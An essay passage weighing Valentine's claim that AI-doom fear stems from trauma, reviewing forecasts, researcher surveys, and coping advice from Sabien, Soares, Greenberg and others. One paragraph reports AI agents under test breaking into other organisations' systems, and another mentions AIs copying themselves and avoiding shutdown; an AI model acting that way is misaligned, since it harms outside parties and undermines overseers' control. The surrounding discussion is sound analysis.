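In June 2025, Valentine asked people on LessWrong to agree on a test in advance. If January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", they would stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He called this something like a "collective emotional stop loss order". An investor who places a stop-loss order tells her broker to sell a share if it falls below a certain price, so that she does not have to decide while she is losing money and hoping for a recovery. Valentine accepted that events might make the test irrelevant, for example if somebody solved the AI problem or if everyone was dead.

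A stop-loss order works because anyone can look up the price of a share. Valentine's test depends instead on the phrase "basically like it does today", which he said he did not know how to define. He hoped readers would help, but they mostly didn't. Without a definition, people have to judge whether the situation feels the same. If people on LessWrong are frightened for reasons unrelated to AI, that judgment relies on the feelings he thinks are distorted.

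Valentine also saw that a forecast can change what happens. *AI 2027* had gone viral, so if its events did not take place, its supporters could say that the warning had worked and that everyone should keep issuing warnings. He asked how anybody would tell a successful warning from a forecast that fear had distorted from the start, and nobody gave him a good answer.

Oliver Habryka objected that 2028 made no sense as a deadline under about 80% of the predictions people had registered, since most people did not expect anything terrible to have happened by then. He expected things to keep getting tenser as AI sped up, but thought the important moment would come later, when companies could no longer make AI more powerful simply by spending more on existing computing capacity.

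If powerful AI has not arrived by January 2028, that will be only weak evidence against most forecasters, because few of them were nearly certain of such an early date. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to understand AI or to see danger where there is none, and that in the second case powerful AI will not arrive before 2028. If she gave it a 20% chance of arriving by then, its absence should lower your confidence in her from 50% to about 44%, since that outcome had an 80% chance even if she was right. If she gave it a 50% chance, your confidence should fall to 33%, and if she gave it 90%, to 9%.

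Valentine conceded that he had failed to engage with the predictions people had actually made, and later wrote that finding a date with "collective weight" was much harder than he had assumed. But he thought Habryka had answered a different question by saying what would make him expect AI later. Valentine wanted to know what people would see if their focus on doom came from distress.

Nobody in the thread identified a sign that would appear by 2028. One person said that an unchanged world would be evidence that AI was further off but "not much evidence" about how dangerous it would be on arrival. They said the obvious test of the danger would be to build a superintelligence without solving the alignment problem, which they compared to pulling a trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded. Another said that their model of AI doom and their model of AI fizzling out "make many of the same predictions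 for the next few years". A third predicted that both sides would feel vindicated in 2028. Valentine would conclude that rationalists never change their minds about doom, and the rationalists would conclude that they were right to ignore him, since they had never been sure that AI would arrive so soon.

Some commenters proposed later dates. One suggested 2032 or 2034, because the growth in computing power for AI would probably slow around 2030. Another thought the community should pick a date by which it was 99% sure that doom would be obvious. Valentine was sceptical of any long wait. If people have a blind spot, he wrote, waiting a decade is part of how they avoid looking at it, and they will find more reasons not to look when the decade is over. This raises Popper's problem again, because Valentine could interpret any later date as a way of not looking, even though Habryka's friends had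 chosen dates in the 2030s for reasons to do with chips and money.

### Whether people talk about what matters or what frightens them

A commenter thought people could already find plenty of evidence to test the claim without waiting for 2028. He suggested comparing the attention a topic gets with its usefulness and its emotional pull. He thought forecasting when AI will arrive has some strategic use but much more emotional pull, and that the reverse is true of interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside an AI system. It would support Valentine if people dwell on arrival dates far more than their usefulness justifies, and count against him if they put more into interpretability than you would expect from its modest emotional pull.

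After looking at many topics in this way, the commenter had the impression that AI safety has two groups, one that consistently plays up whatever is most emotionally striking and one that engages strategically. The commenter thought Valentine was basically right about the first group and basically wrong about the second. Both the commenter and Valentine guessed that the first group was the majority, but neither gave any figures.

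This is the most practical test anyone in the thread proposed, but it depends on knowing how much each topic matters, and people disagree about that. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably do the most good if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years, and that efforts to make the future better if humanity avoids a takeover probably do the most good if automation takes longer. If so, someone choosing between the two kinds of work has a practical reason to care about when AI research will be automated.

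The dates matter less to other people. In another LessWrong discussion, one person thought that whether AI was ten or thirty years away would seldom change what an alignment researcher should do, and that drastic steps such as buying up the chip companies would start to merit serious consideration only if it was about five years away. Someone replied that people who work on policy find forecasts quite relevant to their decisions. A researcher who reads about arrival dates every night may therefore be feeding a fear, even though reading the same posts is part of a policy official's job.

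People may also talk about dates because others keep asking for them, whatever their own feelings about AI. One worried reader of the 2025 post agreed that the community spends too much energy on forecasts, but said that *AI 2027* appeared after what felt like a million requests for a timeline.

Even a sensible community could end up with lopsided priorities. A comment in the thread quotes an argument in which everyone starts with an entirely correct belief. Each funder ranks projects by importance and pays for only the top few. Because their rankings are the same, they all fund the same projects, and something that would help in thirty years gets no money. To an outsider this would look like an obsession with the near future, but each funder would only have failed to check what the others were funding.

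Someone could test this properly by asking one panel to rate how much each of twenty AI safety topics matters and another to rate how alarming each one is, without telling either panel what the test is for. They could then count the posts and the hours of paid work on each topic. Both counts matter because people might post mostly about when advanced AI will arrive but spend their working hours studying the insides of language models. If alarming topics got more attention than equally important dull ones, Valentine's claim about what spreads would look stronger. That would still leave open whether trauma was the cause, because alarming subjects also get extra attention elsewhere, as when newspapers give more space to murders than to heart disease.

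### Whether forecasts keep receding

Valentine's comparison with a Shepard tone suggests another test. He thought that if fear was biasing forecasts, AI should keep arriving later than people predicted, but he called this a slow and noisy test.

Some sceptics have long suspected that people who hope for a great technological change tend to predict it will come just before they expect to die, so that they will live to see it. This is sometimes called the Maes-Garreau law. If fear of death drives predictions about AI, the predicted dates should bunch near the end of each forecaster's expected life. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with the forecasters' ages and found no such bunching.

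"How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" found that more than a third of predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and that forecasters already proved wrong had chosen similar distances. That looks suspicious, because a date twenty years away is near enough to be exciting and far enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. The pattern supports the idea that people choose convenient dates, but it doesn't show that fear is the reason. A prediction of "twenty years" made in 2012 also can't be fully checked until 2032.

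A forecaster's predicted date can also keep moving later without any mistake on her part. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds powerful AI, and a forecaster knows this. In 2025 she says it will more likely than not arrive within about six and a half years. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, she gives the same estimate again, and her date is now five years later. Anyone who read only her dates would think she was giving a false impression that powerful AI was always getting closer.

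It is better to track the probability she gives for a fixed year. At the start of 2025 she would put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2034 at 65%. If it hadn't arrived by the start of 2030, she would lower that to 41%. But there was also a 41% chance that it would arrive in those five years, which would have raised her figure to 100%. Averaged over both outcomes, her figure stays at 65%. A biased forecaster's figures would fall on average, but we see only one history of AI, so a single falling forecast can't show whether she is biased.

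Forecasts have moved in both directions. A commenter on the 2025 post noted that the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in January 2027. By late July 2026, according to Metaculus's own list of questions, the date had become August 2028. The forecast had slipped by about nineteen months in about thirteen months, so the milestone was further away than before. Valentine predicted this, but the Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a particular set of tests, including an old video game, and the date can slip because nobody has entered an AI for them.

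The group behind *AI 2027* has not only postponed its forecasts but also moved them earlier. By mid-2025 one co-writer's date had slipped by about a year, and they gave a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. In April 2026 the group moved its central estimates earlier.

The commenter who refused to name the one insight he thought was missing also described how his forecast had changed over twenty years. From 2004 to 2007 he expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045. By about 2018 he had largely stopped expecting it, because nothing like ChatGPT existed. GPT-3 made him nervous, its successors brought him back to his original dates, and by 2025 he expected it around 2035. He may be wrong, but he said he would change his mind substantially if progress was still stalled in 2035.

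An event can still happen after its predicted date has slipped repeatedly. Another commenter recalled that the developers of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, had delayed a planned change to the system for years. In June 2022 the commenter's brother bet that the change would take at least two more years, but it happened that September.

### Whether calm outsiders share the concern

Prominent researchers such as Hinton and Bengio are worried about AI doom, which already counts against trauma as the main source of the belief. Surveys suggest that many less famous researchers also take the danger seriously, but think it less likely than many people on LessWrong do.

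*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It was run by AI Impacts, a research group that grew out of the rationalist world. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The typical answer to most of these questions was about 5%. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, so the answers may not represent the whole field.

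About two-thirds of the survey's respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. It is hard to describe these optimists as projecting their own distress onto the world. The survey doesn't rule out that fear inflates the estimates of some people on LessWrong, many of whom give figures much higher than 5%. But those people have also usually spent longer on the arguments, which could explain the difference too.

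People with good forecasting records are less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for AI causing human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting world events, gave 0.38%.

The institute then ran what it called an adversarial collaboration to find out why people disagree about the danger from AI. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. They spent about eight weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. By the end, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether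 outside evaluators would discover that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

That result suggests that January 2028 probably won't settle the argument, because people who had tried hard to find a decisive near-term test could not find one. It is also a problem for a theory that attributes stubbornness to trauma. Both groups held to their views after weeks of argument, and nobody supposes that childhood trauma made the superforecasters sceptical. The two groups were closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, with the sceptics at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their disagreement seems to be about how quickly the world can change.

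### What has happened since June 2025

As of October 2026, Valentine's checkpoint is still fifteen months away, and AI systems have become much more capable since he proposed it. In July 2025, a month after his post, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians in the world. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and AI experts about 9%. Many of the tests that researchers used to measure AI systems are now too easy for newer models.

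One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* said that continued revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic through 2025 and 2026 would be an early sign that progress was not about to slow. Both companies' revenues have grown quickly. The commenter added that much of the growth might come from investors' money, in which case it could vanish if AI stopped improving.

These facts bear on how soon powerful AI might come, but they don't show that it will be dangerous, and they are little evidence about anyone's psychology. They make the psychological claim harder to test, because the clearest test needs a period in which little changes, and much has changed since Valentine wrote. The mistaken forecasts about the Olympiad show that calm people can be wrong too, since the more relaxed group was further off.

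In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. Barnett and his co-authors had argued in 2025 that people rarely catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and these incidents involved no such plot. But the agents did cause harm outside the limits of a test, as people worried about AI had predicted. The incidents are direct evidence about the danger, though they don't show whether a particular reader in 2022 believed the warnings for good reasons.

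If the same users reacted as strongly to trivial product announcements as to the break-ins, that would suggest they were not paying much attention to the facts. A commenter in 2025 described something close to this when he complained that Twitter panicked whenever OpenAI did anything attention-grabbing. Anyone could test for this pattern by comparing the posts from those weeks, preferably with raters who don't know which event each post is about.

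People who work at the leading AI companies, including some chief executives, have also called for slower AI development. Executives stand to gain from speed, which makes their warnings more credible. However, some people at these companies have long had social ties to the LessWrong community, so their warnings are not fully independent of it, and a company that is ahead might also want its rivals to slow down. Their statements are some evidence that the danger is real, but weak evidence about whether trauma causes people to believe in it.

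No one has yet run the tests that would best distinguish between the explanations. The table lists what you would expect to see under each explanation. More than one of them could be partly true.

| What to look at | If old pain or anxiety inflates the belief | If alarming ideas simply spread more easily | If people are mostly responding to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year in which AI hardly improves | People stay as alarmed as before, or become more so | Grim forecasts still get the most attention | People become less alarmed about the near future |
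| Worried people after treatment for anxiety, with no discussion of AI | Their p(doom) falls | Their p(doom) hardly changes | Their p(doom) hardly changes |
| Calm outsiders who study both sides' best arguments | They give much lower odds than the community does | They give lower odds, because they have heard the less gripping arguments too | They give similar odds |
| Many forecasts for fixed dates | Frightened people's forecasts are usually too early | The best-known forecasts are too early, while others are about right | Forecasts are too early about as often as too late |
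| Attention to different topics | Anxious people dwell on alarming topics | Everyone hears most about alarming topics, including calm people | Topics get attention roughly in line with their importance |
| January 2028, if powerful AI has not arrived | People find new reasons for the same level of dread | A new short forecast becomes the popular one | People who were confident of an early date change their minds a lot, and others only a little |

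## What to do about the fear

People who can't sleep for fear of AI have to decide what to do about the fear before anyone has settled where it comes from. Valentine in effect advises them to attend to the feeling before the problem (claim 4), and he could be right about that even if he is wrong about trauma.

Hardly anyone in the debate denies that such people should do something about their fear. The disagreement is over what would help and whether it has to come before any work on AI.

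### What taking AI seriously costs people

Anna Salamon's *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) describes people she talked to who lost rest and small pleasures such as hot cocoa. Some also gave up learning mathematics or history for fun because work on AI seemed so much more valuable. Some lost interest in their jobs or their partners' lives. Others began to doubt that honesty mattered when the stakes were so high, or assumed that a random person at an AI safety organisation knew better than they did which career they should choose.

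Salamon compares many of them to someone who has just stopped believing in God and isn't sure why they should get out of bed. There are plenty of other good reasons to get up, but a person who always relied on the religious one needs time to find them. She also thinks some of these people were reeling from the thought of their own death and the death of everything they belonged to.

She puts part of the blame on the community's teaching. CFAR's workshops encouraged people to question their feeling that an idea was "yucky" and to ask what outcome each action served. This helped them think about strange subjects like AI, but it also weakened the habits that stop people from accepting nonsense or giving their whole lives to one goal. If she is right, some of the harm came from how people learned to think about AI, and revisiting childhood pain wouldn't undo it. She suggests that those affected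 talk to others who have been through the same thing and hear why hobbies and honesty still matter when the stakes are high.

A recent survey found similar strain among people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and related causes. It was run by the team of Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt, and 54% anxiety or worry. Only 22% reported fear of death. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, that between 60 and 110 people answered each question and that very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

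The sample is small, people who were struggling may have been keener to answer, and the survey would have missed anyone who had already broken down and left. Still, these respondents mentioned guilt more than twice as often as fear of death. Most of them sound less like people in terror than people who feel they are never allowed to stop.

Some people are in much worse shape, such as the readers of "Here's the exit" who described spiralling or severe clinical distress. One reader commented under a later essay on coping that they were "still not okay" and envied their wife, who as far as they knew had never heard of any of this. They resented AI researchers and MIRI's declarations of defeat, and had more or less decided to leave LessWrong for good. Anyone who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide needs a doctor or a crisis line, whatever the cause.

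### Getting sober

Valentine calls his remedy landing on Earth and getting sober. When a thought about AI comes up, he tells people to pause, notice how their body feels, breathe for a few seconds, and then carry on with what they were doing. Someone reading at a desk might notice the screen in front of them and their feet on the floor. He wants people to do this kindly, without trying to feel all their fear at once, and he warns that it is slow.

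The programmer who reads AI forecasts every evening, for example, would put the phone down when he noticed his chest tighten. He would pay attention to the tightness for a few breaths without deciding what it was about, then return to the forecast if he liked. Valentine would expect the programmer to be able to bear the feeling after some months, and to want the forecasts less.

For further help, Valentine recommends Irene Lyon, who teaches "trauma processing" in free videos and whose approach is similar to Peter Levine's. Researchers have tested Levine's method, Somatic Experiencing, in a few controlled trials. In Israel, Danny Brom and colleagues randomly assigned 63 people with PTSD to fifteen weekly sessions or a waiting list. They reported in 2017 that the treatment reduced PTSD symptoms by about one standard deviation, a large effect, and also reduced depression. But because people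 on the waiting list knew they weren't being treated yet, the trial can't show whether the improvement came from attention to the body or whether an hour a week with any sympathetic therapist would have helped as much.

A Danish team led by Tonny Andersen published a less encouraging trial the same year. They gave some of 91 patients with chronic back pain and symptoms of PTSD a short course of Somatic Experiencing on top of their usual treatment. Those patients' PTSD symptoms and fear of movement improved more than the others', but the researchers doubted that the benefit was big enough to matter much in practice.

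These trials make the method look promising for people with PTSD, though treatments such as trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy have been tested in many more trials. The trials offer much less support for what Valentine recommends. The patients had a therapist in the room, whereas his readers have an essay and some videos. Most people who dread AI don't have PTSD, and neither trial measured what patients believed about the future.

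Valentine's practice does have one advantage, because paying attention to a tight chest doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In a standard technique from cognitive behavioural therapy, patients weigh the evidence for and against a frightening thought. That works well for someone who fears that a friend who hasn't texted back has stopped liking them, but Greenberg thinks it is "really unhelpful" for people who have spent years weighing the evidence about AI and still think the danger is serious.

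The essay was a poor introduction to the method. The commenter who did trauma work and froze while skimming it got a large dose of what Valentine wanted people to approach gradually.

### Whether the feeling has to come first

Richard Ngo accepted much of this. He thought attention to the body was a great tool, and had used it to calm his annoyance while reading the post. But he objected to the idea that people should deal with their traumas before getting to work, because he thought almost all the good and important work in history was done by people who were still coming to terms with their emotions.

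Valentine said this was a caricature of his position. He was concerned with one pattern, the habit of fleeing an inner pain by thinking about AI, and he saw "basically no point" in someone working on AI risk until they had dissolved it. He wasn't asking people to heal everything before they worked on AI, which he doubted was possible. He accepted that a person might instead learn to notice the pattern starting and keep it from taking control, but he thought most people would find it easier to face the pain. Ngo corrected his description of Valentine's view and said he disagreed with the corrected version too.

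Valentine argues that until people face the pain, everything they do will be at least partly a distraction from it, and they won't be able to tell which part. But work that is partly a distraction can still be good. A surgeon who takes extra shifts because she can't bear her empty house can still help her patients recover.

Ngo also worried that "trauma first" could take over someone's life in the same way as the idea that they must track every factor that might affect AI. Under either idea, one thing supposedly matters more than everything else and needs all of a person's attention. Another commenter, who had made this mistake and seen several friends make it, said that needing to fix your trauma before you can do anything can paralyse you as much as needing to save the world. Valentine agreed that people can get lost in "navel-gazing", and compared them to an alcoholic who works on his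 traumas in general but never admits that he drinks. He thought people would avoid this if they worked on the right pattern.

Even so, it is unclear how anyone would know they had finished. A calm person might have faced the pain, but Valentine also believes that frightened people eventually go numb, and a numb person may feel calm too. Someone who took his rule seriously could look for buried fear for years without knowing whether they were ready to start work.

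The order probably matters more for some kinds of work than others. Ngo thought his objection was strongest for concrete research and weaker for high-level strategy, on which he thinks rationalists spend far too much time. This makes sense, because a researcher who runs an experiment badly out of panic will often find out within weeks, while someone who plans strategy for the next twenty years in a panic may never learn that the plan was bad. A frightened person could reasonably start on experiments while seeing a therapist, and put off decisions that are hard to reverse, such as dropping out of a degree.

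Some of Greenberg's respondents said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. Rodriguez takes this to mean that being able to act was easier to bear than passive dread. This is evidence against a strict rule that people should deal with their feelings first, but it isn't decisive, because Valentine would also expect work to bring relief if it was a distraction. It would help to know whether the relief lasted when respondents took time off.

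### Keeping the belief without the dread

Other writers have tried to help people who are convinced that the danger is real and intend to stay convinced. Nate Soares's 2015 essay "Detach the Grim-o-Meter" observed that many people seem to have an inner gauge of how grim things are, and feel obliged to keep it accurate. Soares said that his readers' gauges had perhaps seven to twelve settings, far too few to track a world of billions of people, and that an accurate gauge would be stuck at the maximum until humanity was safe.

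He advised people to match how grim they feel to their immediate situation, getting grimmer when a task is hard and they need to buckle down, and less grim when they can rest. Someone can look at the worst things in the world, feel a cold resolve about them, and then enjoy a picnic.

Duncan Sabien often advises children not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head. A boy who can't feel all right until his parents admit they were unfair has given them control of how he feels. *A Way to Be Okay* (Sabien, 2023) applies this advice to extinction. A person who can be okay only if humanity survives has made their wellbeing depend on something they can't control. Sabien suggests that they aim instead to do the best they can with what they have, which nothing can take away.

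Sabien thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve, and that nothing he tries will work. He also says that he has grieved, and that he makes plans and still feels joy. If his account of himself is accurate, a person can hold a very bleak view of AI without living in terror.

His spouse, Logan Strohl, replied that the essay seemed somewhat self-deceptive. Strohl had once written about a man who can't marry the princess he loves and decides that a rich brewer's widow is just as good. Someone who changes their goal whenever it becomes hard to reach may stop noticing what they have lost. Sabien agreed that this would be terrible, and said he still values things he can't have and is angry that he can't have them. Another commenter still couldn't see how someone could do this and be okay, because being upset seems to be part of recognising that something is bad.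 Sabien answered that he can be upset without suffering.

His goal could also become a new source of guilt, since a conscientious person can always suspect that they could have done more. Sabien tries to prevent this by arguing that the extra effort was often impossible, and that people blame themselves for not taking an option they only imagined having.

Readers who liked the essay said the change took a long time. One thought it had taken about three years, although they got halfway in a month or two once they worked at it deliberately. Another had been grieving on and off for two years and said rituals with other people had helped most, including two small solstice gatherings in the woods.

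Gretta Duleba wrote *Another Way to Be Okay* alongside Sabien's essay, for people who are "pretty freaked out" about any of several threats, including climate change and pandemics. By April 2023, the LessWrong resource list *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* recommended both essays and Valentine's "Here's the exit", although Valentine tells readers that their dread isn't really about AI and Sabien assumes that it is.

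Greenberg's advice from the summer of 2026 is more practical. He asks people to imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel and decide where they would set it. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, was still drawn to the idea that great fear is the correct response to great danger, but she immediately said she would turn hers far down, though not to zero. For people who check the news compulsively, he recommends choosing a few trusted sources and reading them at set times, because most updates only revive a fear the reader already had. He points out that even an Olympic athlete who cares only about winning takes days off.

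Salamon probably wouldn't want to eliminate the fear entirely either. She thinks researchers often do better work when they can picture a danger vividly, much as the physicist Richard Feynman insisted on picturing what his equations described. But one member of the effective altruism community reported that for about six months they had felt emotionally what they already believed about AI and their own death. They thought the change had probably reduced the good they did.

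In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky (2025) answered readers who ask how he copes, though he doubted, as the title suggests, that a more precise answer would help them. Under three headings, listed by the podcast Askwho Casts AI, he tells people to act like an intelligent character, not to make the end of the world about themselves, and to "just decide to be sane". A commenter with excessive anxiety replied that nothing in the post seemed directly helpful for that. This is the obvious weakness of the advice, since most people who could simply decide to stop panicking would already have done so.

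Despite their disagreements, Yudkowsky and Valentine both think that some people suffer partly because they see themselves as the main character in a story, as does Soares. Valentine came to distrust the thrill he had got from his fear. Yudkowsky warns people against treating the apocalypse as their own drama, and Soares told readers that they weren't in a story. People can stop seeing themselves this way without settling how likely doom is.

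### Whether frightened people make the danger worse

Valentine also puts the feeling first because he believes that people who act on AI while "drunk" on fear will make things worse. Their alarm, he thinks, sets off alarm in others, who then act on it too.

There is decent evidence for the milder claim that distress makes people less effective. In Greenberg's survey, 52% said that psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness. A commenter on *A request to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable* listed despair, resignation and generalised anxiety among the least useful emotions, because people who feel them tend to wait passively for disaster. But doing little good because of fear doesn't in itself increase the danger.

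Valentine's one concrete example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed ten days before he posted. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised large sums to effective altruist causes and was later convicted of fraud. Valentine says the affair was "totally" an instance of tangled trauma, but he doesn't show that anybody at FTX was acting out of dread. Greed and overconfidence would explain the fraud at least as well.

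He could have made a stronger case by pointing to the AI companies. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to keep powerful AI from being developed carelessly or for the benefit of a few, and several OpenAI employees who worried about safety left to start Anthropic. Both companies now compete to build the systems their founders warned about. If those people had worried less, fewer companies might be competing. That would show that concern about AI can backfire, but not that panic was to blame, because a calm person might also have decided it was better to build the technology carefully than to leave it to others.

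Fear has also done good. In the 1950s many people feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and their alarm helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Greenberg's grandfather thought the Nazis would take over the world, so he fought them.

Salamon's account suggests another way worried people could do damage. Someone who believes the whole future is at stake may decide it is fine to mislead a funder or exaggerate a result. They could decide this while calm, so breathing exercises wouldn't change it. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, she argues that many of the ordinary reasons for honesty apply even more strongly when the stakes are high. A person who accepted that argument would be less likely to do harm, however frightened they were.
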